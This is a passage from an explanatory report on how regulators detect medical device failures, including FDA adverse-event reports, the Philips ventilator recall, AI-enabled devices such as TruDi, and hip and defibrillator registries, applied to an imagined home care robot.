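Alemzadeh and colleagues could also estimate rates, because the robots' manufacturer published how many procedures surgeons performed with them each year. There were about 550 reports per 100,000 procedures from 2004 to 2011, and about 1,000 in 2013. Reported injuries and deaths had stayed roughly constant since 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures, so the increase in total reports doesn't by itself show that the robots had become much more dangerous.

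The change was probably in the reporting. In 2012 the manufacturer changed how it reported events, mainly broken instrument cables, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about the safety of robotic surgery. Reports of broken instruments jumped at about that time. Even the steady rate of injuries and deaths depends on the assumption that manufacturers report nearly all such events because the law requires it. The Philips case below shows that they do not always do so.

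Failures are also easier to detect in surgical robots than in a care robot in an apartment. Several trained people watch every operation, so somebody notices if a metal fragment falls into a patient, and the hospital has a record that the operation took place.

### Infusion pumps and software faults

Infusion pumps deliver drugs or nutrients into the body at a set rate. The FDA received about 56,000 reports on them from 2005 to 2009, some involving deaths, and in April 2010 it began an initiative to make the pumps safer. The most common problems were software defects, confusing controls, and mechanical or electrical failures. One software fault made a pump register a single key press as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could give the patient 100.

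The infusion pump reports worked as intended. Overdoses at many hospitals suggested that the pumps' design made nurses' mistakes likely, or that the nurses had pressed the right keys and the pumps were at fault. Any one of these overdoses would have looked like a nurse's mistake. The FDA responded by asking manufacturers for more evidence about design and software before sale, which addressed the whole class of product rather than one faulty batch.

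The reports could not reliably show what share of failures were due to software. A nurse can report that a pump stopped but usually cannot tell whether the cause was a software fault or a worn motor, so the manufacturer has to find out. The same would be true of a robot that lets go too early, but its AI model would be another possible cause.

Reports have prompted other FDA warnings. *Study calls for proactive surveillance of device AEs* (Schneider, 2020) describes Noam Tau and Daniel Shepshelovich's analysis of the agency's safety communications. They found that the FDA relied mainly on direct reports and on surveillance that regulators had started, and they thought this reliance might delay the detection of harm.

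### The complaints that Philips did not pass on

In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines and ventilators, according to MedTech Dive. The machines contained foam that could break down and release toxic material into the user's lungs. Many users had sleep apnoea and wore a mask connected to the machine every night.

ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* found that Philips had received thousands of complaints before the recall and had not notified the FDA of them. Customers had described respiratory illness, kidney and liver conditions, and cancer. The FDA itself had received hundreds of complaints over many years but had never ordered a recall.

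Most of the evidence never left the company, and the regulator did not act on the part it received, so a better database would not have fixed either failure.

The harms were also hard to trace to the device from individual reports. People who use breathing machines are often already in poor health, and many people develop cancer without any exposure to foam, so one user's cancer is very weak evidence of a problem with the machine. Black particles in the tubing would be much better evidence, but only if the person who sees them connects them with the foam and the company investigates. Similarly, a report that a care robot's arm opened before the person was upright is more likely to be useful than a report that the person fell.

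Since 2021 the FDA has received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the Philips machines. A reporter only has to suspect a connection, and a famous recall gives families a reason to suspect one, so the number does not show that the foam killed 500 people. Philips has said that the foam caused "no appreciable harm", and it agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle lawsuits without admitting fault. Reports that arrive after a recall cannot easily show whether the foam caused the deaths, and they come too late to serve as a warning.

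### Late, misclassified and hidden reports

Philips is an extreme case, but late reporting is common. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date manufacturers learned of an event with the date the FDA received their report. The study covered more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, including 13,587 about deaths, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*.

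Manufacturers filed 13.6% of the reports after the 30-day deadline, including 9.1% (about 400,000 reports) filed after more than 180 days, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). Many others had missing or invalid dates, so nobody outside the companies could tell whether they were on time. The data do not establish the claim in some press coverage that manufacturers miss the deadline for nearly a third of reports, because that figure counts reports with missing or invalid dates as late.

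Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*. The FDA could therefore make a large difference by pursuing a few companies, but the delays are a problem for anyone studying those devices. HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* (2025) lists infusion pumps among the products with many late reports, more than a decade after the FDA's initiative.

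The study measured only the delay after a manufacturer learned of an event, so it left out the time a patient or hospital took to tell the manufacturer. If a robot gets a new AI model every two weeks, even a report filed on time can arrive two versions after the failure. A report that takes 180 days arrives about 12 versions later, when engineers may no longer be running the model that failed.

Reports can also be in the wrong category. According to the same BMJ article, as described by MedTech Dive, reports often list patient deaths as injuries or malfunctions. Alemzadeh and colleagues had found a similar problem in the robotic surgery data, where 160 reports filed as "malfunction" or "other" described a patient injury. Not every mismatch is an error, however. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that a report may mention a death without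 counting as a death report if the reporter does not believe that the device may have played a part. But the reporter is usually the manufacturer, which is then judging its own product. A researcher who searches only for death reports will miss deaths that the manufacturer judged unrelated to the device.

Other reports were not public. The FDA can exempt a company from the normal rules and let it report quarterly or annually. Under a programme called alternative summary reporting, some manufacturers sent the agency spreadsheets of events instead of individual reports, and the public database, MAUDE, did not include them. KFF Health News obtained records showing that companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. A surgeon checking MAUDE before choosing an instrument could have found a handful of problems when the FDA had received reports of thousands.

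The FDA ended the programme in 2019. It has since released the old data and, according to its announcement, added fields to MAUDE that show how many events a report covers. But *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study which found that summary reporting had continued under exemptions the agency never made public. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer described an adverse event without identifying a problem in the device or its use. In 11%, it wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

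There is a reasonable case for summary reports, but they are efficient only for problems that somebody already understands. The 4.4 million reports in Everhart and colleagues' study amount to about 1.3 million a year, and FDA staff learn little from reading about the same broken clip thousands of times. The FDA defended the old programme as a more efficient way to review events. Makers of care robots could ask to file summaries too, because a large fleet that logs every slip of the gripper could generate a very large number of malfunction reports. But if 500 slips go into one line of a spreadsheet, nobody can notice that 40 of them happened in the week after an update.

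### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The number of reports about a device depends on how much people use it, how often it causes harm and how often somebody reports the harm. As a formula:

reports = amount of use × events per use × share of events reported

MAUDE contains reports of adverse events, but not the number of devices in use or the share of events that go unreported. Suppose one robot has 30 reports of falls and another has 10. If the first robot is in 10,000 homes and the second is in 1,000, the second has over three times as many reports per home. If families also report half of the first robot's falls but only a tenth of the second's, the second has about 17 times as many falls per home. The FDA therefore says not to use these reports to calculate rates, follow them over time or compare devices.

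Raw report counts can be misleading. In openFDA's figures for reports received from April 29 to August 27, 2026, the most common device problem was an implant's failure to fuse with bone, with 172,790 reports. "Unintended movement" had 20,253, and "computer software problem" had 11,850. The implants may just be very common, or their makers may be thorough about reporting this problem, so the counts don't show that implants are 15 times as dangerous as software.

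For a care robot, even the right denominator is debatable. For falls, the number of times the robot helps someone to stand would be much better than the number of homes that have one, which is easy to count but includes homes where the robot is not used. Only the maker is likely to know how often the robot helps someone to stand, and the rule on individual reports does not require the maker to publish that number.

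### Comparing shares of reports

When analysts can't calculate a rate of harm because they don't know how much a device is used, they often calculate a proportional reporting ratio. They divide the share of one product's reports that mention a particular harm by the same share for other products. If 10% of the reports on one robot mention a fall, against 4% of the reports on other robots, the ratio is 2.5, and falls with that robot deserve a closer look.

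The surgical robot data make it possible to check this method, because they include the number of procedures as well. Here the comparison is between groups of operations rather than products, but the arithmetic is the same. The figures are Alemzadeh and colleagues' for 2007 to 2013, except for the shares and proportional ratios, which follow from them:

| | Heart, chest, head and neck surgery | Gynaecology, urology and general surgery | Ratio |
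|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 74,709 | 1,661,891 | |
| All reports | 447 | 5,209 | |
| Deaths: share of reports | 8.7% (39) | 1.8% (94) | 4.8 |
| Deaths: per 100,000 procedures | 52.2 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| Injuries: share of reports | 15.2% (68) | 22.8% (1,188) | 0.7 |
| Injuries: per 100,000 procedures | 91.0 | 71.5 | 1.3 |

The proportional ratio correctly indicates that deaths were more common in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, but it understates the difference by about half. It gets the direction wrong for injuries, which make up a smaller share of the reports on these operations but were slightly more frequent per procedure, although that difference was not quite statistically significant. This happens because these operations generated nearly twice as many reports of all kinds per procedure. A proportional ratio cannot detect a product whose problems all increase together, because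 the mix of reports stays the same.

Even the figures per procedure do not show that the robot was to blame, because heart surgery patients are sicker and surgeons had less practice operating on them with a robot. Alemzadeh and colleagues also had to estimate the number of these operations by subtracting the procedures in other specialties from the total.

The ratio is also easy to distort. Suppose 20 of a robot's 200 reports describe falls, compared with 40 out of 1,000 for other robots, which gives the ratio of 2.5 above. The maker then starts to report brief motor stalls that it used to ignore, which adds 600 reports. Falls are now 2.5% of the robot's reports, and the ratio drops to 0.6. The robot looks safer than its competitors, although just as many people are falling.

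Publicity can instead raise the ratio. If the maker's reporting habits stay the same but a news story prompts families to report 30 old falls, the robot has 50 fall reports out of 230, and the ratio rises to 5.4, again without any change in the robot. An analyst can partly guard against both effects by checking when the events happened and who reported them, and by comparing falls with other injuries rather than with all reports.

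Care robots are also hard to compare with one another because there are few of them and they do different things, and no adjustment of this kind removes that difficulty. A robot that steadies people will have a larger share of falls among its reports than one that plays exercise videos, even if it prevents more falls than it causes. Comparing it only with other robots that steady people would be fairer, but if they all let go too early, falls will make up a similar share of each robot's reports and none will stand out.

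## What adverse-event reports miss when a device contains AI

A surgeon can see that an instrument has broken, but a person relying on an AI model may not notice when it starts giving worse answers, because the rest of the device may work exactly as before and the person may not know enough to doubt the answers. Few AI-enabled devices on the market do anything like a care robot's job, but the adverse-event reports on them are the best available test of whether the reporting system detects this kind of failure.

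### How many reports AI-enabled devices receive

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) searched MAUDE for reports on AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2010 to 2023. Its final dataset links 943 reports to 823 devices. About 91% of the reports describe malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI.

Two products account for 63% of the reports. One is a laboratory instrument from bioMérieux that identifies microbes in patient samples, and the other is a blood glucose meter from DarioHealth that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own breakdown does not support the 98% figure, because the four product types with the most reports make up 776 of the 943, or 82%, and no four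 devices can account for more than that.

Even the lower figure is a striking concentration, but it doesn't mean these products are bad. Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers may just be unusually careful about reporting.

All 943 reports omit the event's location, 32% omit its date, and 30% omit the reporter's occupation, compared with 90%, 22% and 13% of reports on medical devices in general. A missing date would be a serious gap in a report on the imagined robot, because the date may be the only clue to which of the year's 26 versions was running. Events in the home can also be hard to investigate. In one report, DarioHealth wrote that a customer had refused to troubleshoot the meter with its staff.

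The other large study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), covers the 691 AI-enabled devices that the FDA cleared from September 1995 to July 2023. By November 2024, MAUDE held 489 reports on them: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These reports concerned only 36 of the devices (5.2%).

The two studies examined overlapping sets of devices, but one found almost twice as many reports, probably because the teams matched reports to products differently. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, explain that most regulators' databases do not label devices as AI-enabled. The FDA keeps a separate list by hand, but its threshold for inclusion is unclear, and researchers have to link the list to the reports on their own.

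Later work gives higher totals but a similar pattern. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, counted 1,852 reports on 1,247 devices up to July 2025. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found MAUDE reports for only 52 of 903 devices. They also searched safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries, and 826 of the devices appeared in neither MAUDE nor those notices.

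Even these small numbers overstate how many reports the FDA receives about AI. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found that nearly a quarter of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices are imaging systems such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners. AI typically plays a supporting role in these systems, such as reducing noise in the picture, but a report about any part of the machine counts as a report on an AI-enabled device. Li and colleagues found a group of reports that the manufacturer had coded as poor image quality, although the descriptions pointed to faulty ultrasound probes.

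Reuters made a similar count in its investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). It found at least 1,401 reports on listed devices from 2021 to October 2025, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That is about 8%, but as with infusion pumps, the true share of software faults could be higher.

### Why most AI-enabled devices have no reports

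In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the British medical AI consultancy Hardian Health found ten FDA categories of stand-alone AI software with no adverse-event reports or recalls. These categories cover 244 devices, including 83 that alert radiologists to urgent scans and 32 that look for signs of cancer. The count may be slightly off, because Babic and colleagues' data include two reports in the category for urgent scans, but two reports for 83 devices would still be very few.

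One possible explanation is that hardly anyone uses these products. Hardian Health considers this unlikely because American radiologists have adopted AI widely. That is a reasonable argument about the products as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular product is widely used. A program with no customers and one that reads thousands of scans a day without a complaint would both have no reports in MAUDE.

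The products might also be very safe, but any program that interprets scans will make some mistakes, and there is little trial evidence that the mistakes are harmless. HealthDay (2026) reports a study in which only three of 1,357 authorized AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. A better argument for safety is that a radiologist usually looks at the scan too and can catch what the software misses, but a person with dementia who lives with a robot has no one checking its work in this way.

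Hardian Health's explanation is that neither manufacturers nor users are reporting. The best evidence is how much manufacturers differ in what they report. The maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning program, filed more than 90 reports on small issues. HeartFlow, whose software simulates blood flow in the heart's arteries, regularly reviews its own results and reports possible missed diagnoses. The blood-flow category has 137 reports. It would be very odd if HeartFlow's software made that many reportable mistakes while dozens of cancer-detection programs made none.

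Some failures may lawfully go unreported, though. Hardian Health suggests that a missed cancer should require a report, but a miss is not always a malfunction in the FDA's sense, because the software may still be performing as intended. If a company states that its software finds 95% of tumours, a missed tumour is part of the expected 5%. The company would still have to report the miss if it may have contributed to a serious injury, but only after learning of the injury, perhaps years later. Poor reporting and this gap in the rule together seem to explain the lack of reports better than rare use or near-perfect software does, although nobody has the data to say how much each contributes.

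### Reports on TruDi before and after AI

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, which take place close to the brain and major arteries. It had been on sale for about three years when its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that the software would now use machine learning. By then, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters found that the FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

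The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for instruments inside the patient's head. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

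Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation that went wrong. Integra also said no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to the injuries. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims, and the cases are continuing.

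Integra is right about what a single report can establish, but its reply does not explain why the number rose so much. Reports increased about ninefold, from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in roughly four years). Heavier use and more complete reporting could account for the whole increase. If surgeons performed three times as many operations a year with TruDi, and people reported three times as large a share of the problems, the count would rise ninefold with no change in the risk per operation.

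Either change is plausible. A product often sells slowly in its first years, and the lawsuits and a new owner could both have affected reporting. Differences in use and reporting can also distort comparisons between products, according to *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a review of MAUDE reports on devices that treat irregular heartbeats.

The reports also do not show which part of TruDi was at fault. Acclarent described the machine learning as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. A wrong instrument position might come from that software, the tracking hardware, or how staff set up the system. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon treated both stroke patients, which makes it even harder to separate faults in the device from the way the surgeon used it.

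The jump in reports is a good reason to investigate. An investigator would need the number of operations before and after the change, and the software version and active functions in each reported case. At TruDi's later rate of 25 reports a year, each two-week version of the imagined robot would receive about one report, which is too few to compare even the raw counts between versions.

### Faults that never become reportable events

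Unlike TruDi's alleged failures, some of the best-known faults of AI models aren't tied to a particular day or patient. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's idea of a malfunction does not fit these faults.

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs, that can worsen its performance. Suppose the robot learned to steady people who were mostly in their seventies. Ten years later, the same owners are frailer and stand up more slowly, so the inputs have changed. If many owners start taking a drug that makes them dizzy, the correct outputs change too, because a posture that used to be safe now often comes before a fall. In both cases the robot does exactly what it did before, so no one has anything to report until a person is hurt, and the report will then describe a fall rather than drift.

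*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a prediction model that the Veterans Health Administration used across the United States. Over time, the model produced more false alarms, and a smaller share of its warnings was correct. Nobody could have detected this decline from a single false alarm.

Some errors are invisible in any single case because the model's output is a probability. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the software hasn't necessarily failed, since an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the estimates are clearly wrong, and only someone with all 100 results can see that.

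Adverse-event reports miss unequal performance for a similar reason. Suppose the robot misunderstands 2% of requests from most users, but 20% from the one user in 20 whose speech is slurred after a stroke. If everyone makes the same number of requests, the overall rate is 2.9%, which looks fine. Each misunderstanding also looks ordinary to the person affected. To find the problem, someone has to know which users have slurred speech and compare their error rate with that of other users.

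Unstable answers are a third difficulty. Babic and colleagues want similar patients to get similar results, and they refer to a mathematical version of this requirement, the Lipschitz property. For inputs x and y and a model f, it states that:

distance between f(x) and f(y) ≤ L × distance between x and y

Here L is a fixed number, so a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output. A robot would violate the spirit of this condition if it told a user who felt "a bit dizzy" to stay seated but offered to help another who felt "slightly dizzy" to stand. Neither user would know what the robot told the other, and an adverse-event report covers only one event, so it would not compare the two responses.

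People also tend not to report a device that is merely useless. In an example from Babic and colleagues, doctors who find a triage program unhelpful ignore it. A family could do the same with a robot whose reminders come at the wrong time, and the manufacturer might take the lack of complaints as a sign that users are satisfied.

### Five failures of the imagined robot

The reporting rule works much better for some of the imagined robot's possible failures than for others. If the robot is legally a medical device and its owner lives alone in a private home, only the manufacturer has a duty to report.

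| Failure | Who would notice | Must the manufacturer report it? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot lets go during a transfer from bed to chair, and the owner breaks a hip | The owner, then paramedics and family | Yes, if it learns of the fall and cannot reasonably rule out the robot's involvement |
| The owner asks for help after a fall, and no call goes out | The owner, and whoever finds them | Yes, if it learns of the failure, even if the owner is unhurt |
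| The robot tells an owner with chest pain not to worry, and it is a heart attack | Possibly nobody, unless the owner survives and mentions the conversation | Probably, if it learns of the conversation, but it has arguments against |
| The robot's arm slips, and the owner regains balance | Nobody, although the robot's logs may record it | Probably, but only once an employee recognizes what happened |
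| The robot helps too much, and the owner slowly loses the strength to stand | Perhaps a physiotherapist; the family may blame ageing | In practice, no |

Of the ways a care robot can fail, a fall during a transfer suits adverse-event reporting best, because there is a serious injury, a time and a machine that was touching the person. The cause is harder to establish. In one MAUDE report, a patient with a negative result from HeartFlow's software later had severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the missed diagnosis to an analyst's mistake rather than to the software. A robot's maker could run the same kind of inquiry only if it had kept the movement data and a record of which version the robot was running, and a less careful company might blame the patient's frailty and investigate no further.

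Users of hospital software have already reported a failure much like a care robot missing a call for help. Babic and colleagues describe two reports that the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody suffered severe harm, but the reports were filed as malfunctions because a repeat could kill someone. They would be easy to overlook alongside the 275 reports on DarioHealth's glucose meter, many of which concern customers' mistakes.

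A care robot's log will contain an error if a phone connection drops, but not if the owner says "I can't get up" and the AI model interprets it as a remark about tiredness. The log will then show a polite and apparently successful conversation, which the manufacturer would not find by searching for failed calls.

False reassurance is harder to classify, because the maker never sold the robot as a source of medical advice. The maker could argue that the conversation was not a medical function, or that the heart attack would have happened anyway. Neither argument is very convincing if the delay kept the owner from getting treatment, since the rule covers devices that "may have" contributed to a death or serious injury. The greater obstacle is that the maker would probably never find out, because an owner who dies cannot describe the conversation and a doctor treating a heart attack has no reason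 to ask what a robot said.

Reading a sample of conversations would be a much better way to find such answers. In 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics where staff used a language model, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin. Sixty-seven of these ended up in the final medical notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no serious adverse events that investigators attributed to the model, so bad advice does not always lead to injury. But those clinics had trained staff who could reject the advice, and the robot's owner has no such help.

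The 30-day deadline starts when the company learns of an event. If a near miss such as the slip exists only as a spike in an unopened motor log, it is at best unclear that the deadline has started. A manufacturer that analyses its logs thoroughly will therefore have more to report than one that doesn't, and will seem to have the more dangerous robot. People rarely report near misses even when they see them. In an earlier analysis of 266 reports on devices with machine learning, cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, only 4% described near misses, compared with 16% that described actual harm.

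The loss of mobility may do the most damage of the five, and the rule barely covers it. A robot that lifts slightly more than necessary gives the owner's legs slightly less work each day. Lasting damage to a body function can legally be a serious injury, but this damage is too gradual to tie to a single event, and many people of that age grow weaker without a robot. Owners might even rate the robot more highly after an update that made it more helpful. The only way to detect the harm is to compare many owners with similar people who had less help or none.

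### Whether the FDA should require AI-specific reports

In autumn 2025, the FDA asked for views on how to monitor AI-enabled devices in real use. It received more than 100 responses, and MedTech Dive reports that they differed largely according to who would have to do the monitoring.

The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) criticizes the reporting system for having categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The association suggests adding fields for a model's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it now serves. It also wants the FDA to consider requiring manufacturers to monitor their products, from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk. It argues that hospitals often cannot see how the models work, and that small rural hospitals lack the staff to check them.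 Hospitals benefit if someone else does the checking, but the argument applies even more strongly to households.

Manufacturers' groups replied that existing requirements are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the trade association AdvaMed as opposing "new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI". Federal quality management rules already require companies to collect feedback, handle complaints, deal with faulty products and make improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already examine device logs as part of this work.

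These rules are broad enough to cover drift or a bad update, and a conscientious robot maker could use them to find every failure in the table. But the findings mostly stay inside the company. Philips was also subject to rules on complaints when it failed to pass on thousands of complaints about its breathing machines. RAPS notes that complaint handling is among the most common problems FDA inspectors have recorded under the latest version of the quality rules.

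The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued more narrowly that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may be low-risk enough to need no special monitoring, while models that keep learning from new data might need more. This distinction does not work well for care robots. Even if each version of the imagined robot were locked, its owner would still get a different model every two weeks. A locked model's performance can also drift as its users and their homes change.

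The hospitals' proposal is also flawed, because stability and shifts in the patient population describe a model's use across many people, and someone reporting a single fall could not fill in those fields. Reporters already leave many simpler fields blank. Babic and colleagues' suggestion seems more workable. Manufacturers would tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a model's training data or conditions of use, and would check explicitly for unstable results. For the imagined robot, each quarterly report would cover six or seven versions. That is too slow to stop a bad version, but it would at least put the changes on record outside the company.

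Individual reports could still usefully record the exact version of the AI running at the time and whether a model, a script or a remote operator was in control. The manufacturer can get both facts from its own records, so a relative reporting the event wouldn't have to diagnose the software. Dan Noyes, a health AI strategist who lives with a chronic illness, made a related request to the FDA, that companies tell patients when they update a model. If a daughter knew that her father's robot had been updated the day before he fell, she might consider whether the update contributed.

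The FDA would also need staff to analyse the extra information. Current and former staff told Reuters that one of the agency's main groups for assessing medical AI had about 40 scientists in early 2025 and then lost about 15 of them to layoffs and departures. The health department says the FDA is still recruiting people with AI expertise.

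## Registries, health records and data sent by the device

Registries record how many patients received each device, which adverse-event reports don't, so analysts can compare failure rates between rival products. Registries can also capture failures when nobody suspects the device. When a surgeon replaces a failed hip implant, the registry records the second operation even if the surgeon, the patient and the manufacturer all blame something else.

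### How joint registries caught the ASR hip

The ASR was a metal-on-metal hip implant that DePuy Orthopaedics, a division of Johnson & Johnson, introduced in 2003. One version capped the top of the thighbone, a procedure called resurfacing, and the other replaced it. In both, a metal ball moved against a metal socket, and in some patients the wear released particles that damaged the bone and soft tissue around the joint.

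Australia was well placed to detect failing hip implants. Every hospital there that replaces joints sends data to a national registry, which checks the data against separate health department records and so captures almost every hip procedure, according to *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement*. The registry's main measure is the revision rate, the share of patients who need another operation on the implant within a given time.

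*What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011) reports that the registry first published concerns about the resurfacing version in 2006. In 2007 it classed that version as an outlier, meaning that its revision rate was more than twice that of all other resurfacing implants combined, a statistically significant difference. Both versions were outliers in 2008 and 2009. DePuy withdrew them from Australia in December 2009 and recalled them worldwide in August 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one.

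Individual surgeons would have struggled to see the problem. De Steiger, Hang and colleagues (2011) calculated that 9.3% of patients with the full replacement version needed a revision within five years, compared with 3.4% of patients with other conventional implants. A surgeon who had implanted 30 of the full replacements would expect about three revisions in that time instead of one, a difference that could easily be bad luck.

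Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, quotes a patient who consulted many doctors over 15 months about a general illness. Neither the patient nor the surgeon suspected the hip implant until the patient saw a television programme about the implants, so nobody would have filed an adverse-event report during those months. The registry would not have recorded the illness either, but it would have counted the operation to remove the implant.

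But the registry could not withdraw the product, and almost three years passed between the end of 2007 and the worldwide recall. DePuy issued that recall only after the registry for England and Wales showed that 12% to 13% of patients had needed a revision within five years. In March 2010, DePuy was still reminding surgeons about correct implanting technique, according to Medsafe's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants Timeline* (2012). A registry shows which product fails more often but not why, so a manufacturer can easily blame the surgeons. Comparing the ASR with other implants weakens that excuse, because surgeons make mistakes with those too. If an implant is unusually hard to position correctly, that is arguably a fault in the implant.

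Some of the harm took much longer to appear. *Framing the failure of medical implants* (Maniatopoulos, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) gives a revision rate of 44% at 10 years.

A registry of care robots could record hip fractures, hospital admissions and moves into nursing homes among everyone who has a robot. If it also followed similar people without one, it could detect the slow loss of strength that adverse-event reports miss. But it could not easily connect that loss to a particular AI model, because someone who has lived with the imagined robot for five years has used about 130 versions of it.

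### Defibrillator leads that failed inside patients

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and gives a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerously fast. Wires called leads connect it to the heart. If a lead breaks, the defibrillator may register electrical noise from the fracture as a racing heart and give the patient painful, unnecessary shocks (Medical Xpress, 2010). A broken lead can also fail to deliver a shock the patient needs.

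Two families of defibrillator leads developed problems in the 2000s, and about 495,000 patients had received them, according to *Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance*. Physicians at one hospital noticed more failures than they expected in the first, Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, and compared the 583 Fidelis leads implanted there with 285 of an older Medtronic model. *Early failure of a small-diameter high-voltage implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead* reports that the Fidelis leads failed significantly sooner, although only six patients had come in with a failure. Five of the six had received multiple needless shocks.

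The same physicians found reports on 679 Fidelis leads in MAUDE, compared with the hospital's six. Without the number of leads implanted, the MAUDE reports could not show that the Fidelis was worse than its predecessor. The hospital could show this because it knew how many of each lead it had implanted.

Medtronic stopped selling the lead in October 2007. Its letter to doctors, *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), reported 665 confirmed fractures in returned leads, out of about 268,000 implanted worldwide. The letter also gave three estimates of the share of leads still working after 30 months: 99.2% based on returned leads, 97.7% from a study that followed patients, and 97.7% from about 25,000 leads that Medtronic monitored remotely. The last two estimates put the failure rate at about 2.3%, nearly three times the rate based on returned leads. As Medtronic acknowledged, an analysis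 of returned leads misses the ones that nobody sends back. Many stay in the patient because removing a lead is dangerous.

Even the better estimates were inconclusive at the time because the difference from the older model's figure of 99.1% was not yet statistically significant, although Medtronic expected it to become so. The company has since updated its notice *Potential Conductor Wire Fracture* (2007) to report 7,329 confirmed events among 279,500 leads.

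Automated monitoring might have detected the faulty lead much earlier. Hauser, Mugglin and colleagues (2012), in *Early detection of an underperforming implantable cardiovascular device*, replayed records from three centres month by month through software that compared the two models. The software flagged Fidelis 13 months after the first implant, two years before Medtronic withdrew it. When they compared only patients with similar characteristics, the alert came after 22 months, still more than a year before the withdrawal. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers already knew which lead was bad. Checking every month for a difference at the usual 5% significance level will also sometimes trigger an alert for a good lead.

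The second family of leads was St. Jude Medical's Riata. Its wires could wear through their insulation from the inside and end up outside the lead, where doctors could see them on an X-ray. Doctors first recognized the problem in 2008, according to NEJM (2012). The company stopped selling the leads in late 2010, and the recall followed in November 2011.

Returned parts were even more misleading for Riata. St. Jude Medical's *Important Product Information Update* (2011) estimated from returns and complaints that 0.10% of leads had wires outside the insulation. A Belfast hospital screened 165 patients with moving X-rays and found the defect in 25 (15%). A Frankfurt hospital reviewed its past records and found it in 2%.

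Of the 25 defective leads in Belfast, 20 still worked normally, so neither patients nor doctors had any reason to complain about them. This explains the gap better than St. Jude Medical's point that 35% of the Belfast patients had a type of Riata especially prone to the defect. The type of lead explains very little, because the company's own estimate for that type was 0.64%. Even if every Belfast patient had received it, the hospital should have found about one case.

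Returned parts still helped to show how the leads failed. Hauser, McGriff and Retel (2012), in *Riata implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead failure*, searched MAUDE for leads that the manufacturer had analysed and found 105 with this kind of wear. These had an average of more than two insulation defects each, some hidden under the coils that deliver the shock, where only a laboratory examination could have found them. But as late as 2012, the FDA's *Premature Insulation Failure in Recalled Riata Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator (ICD) Leads* stated that there was not enough information to determine how often or how soon the insulation failed, and the agency ordered studies to find out.

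If a robot's gripper wears out, an engineer can examine the returned part in the same way. But when an AI model is faulty, there is no part to return, and the next update may replace the model before anyone asks for a copy.

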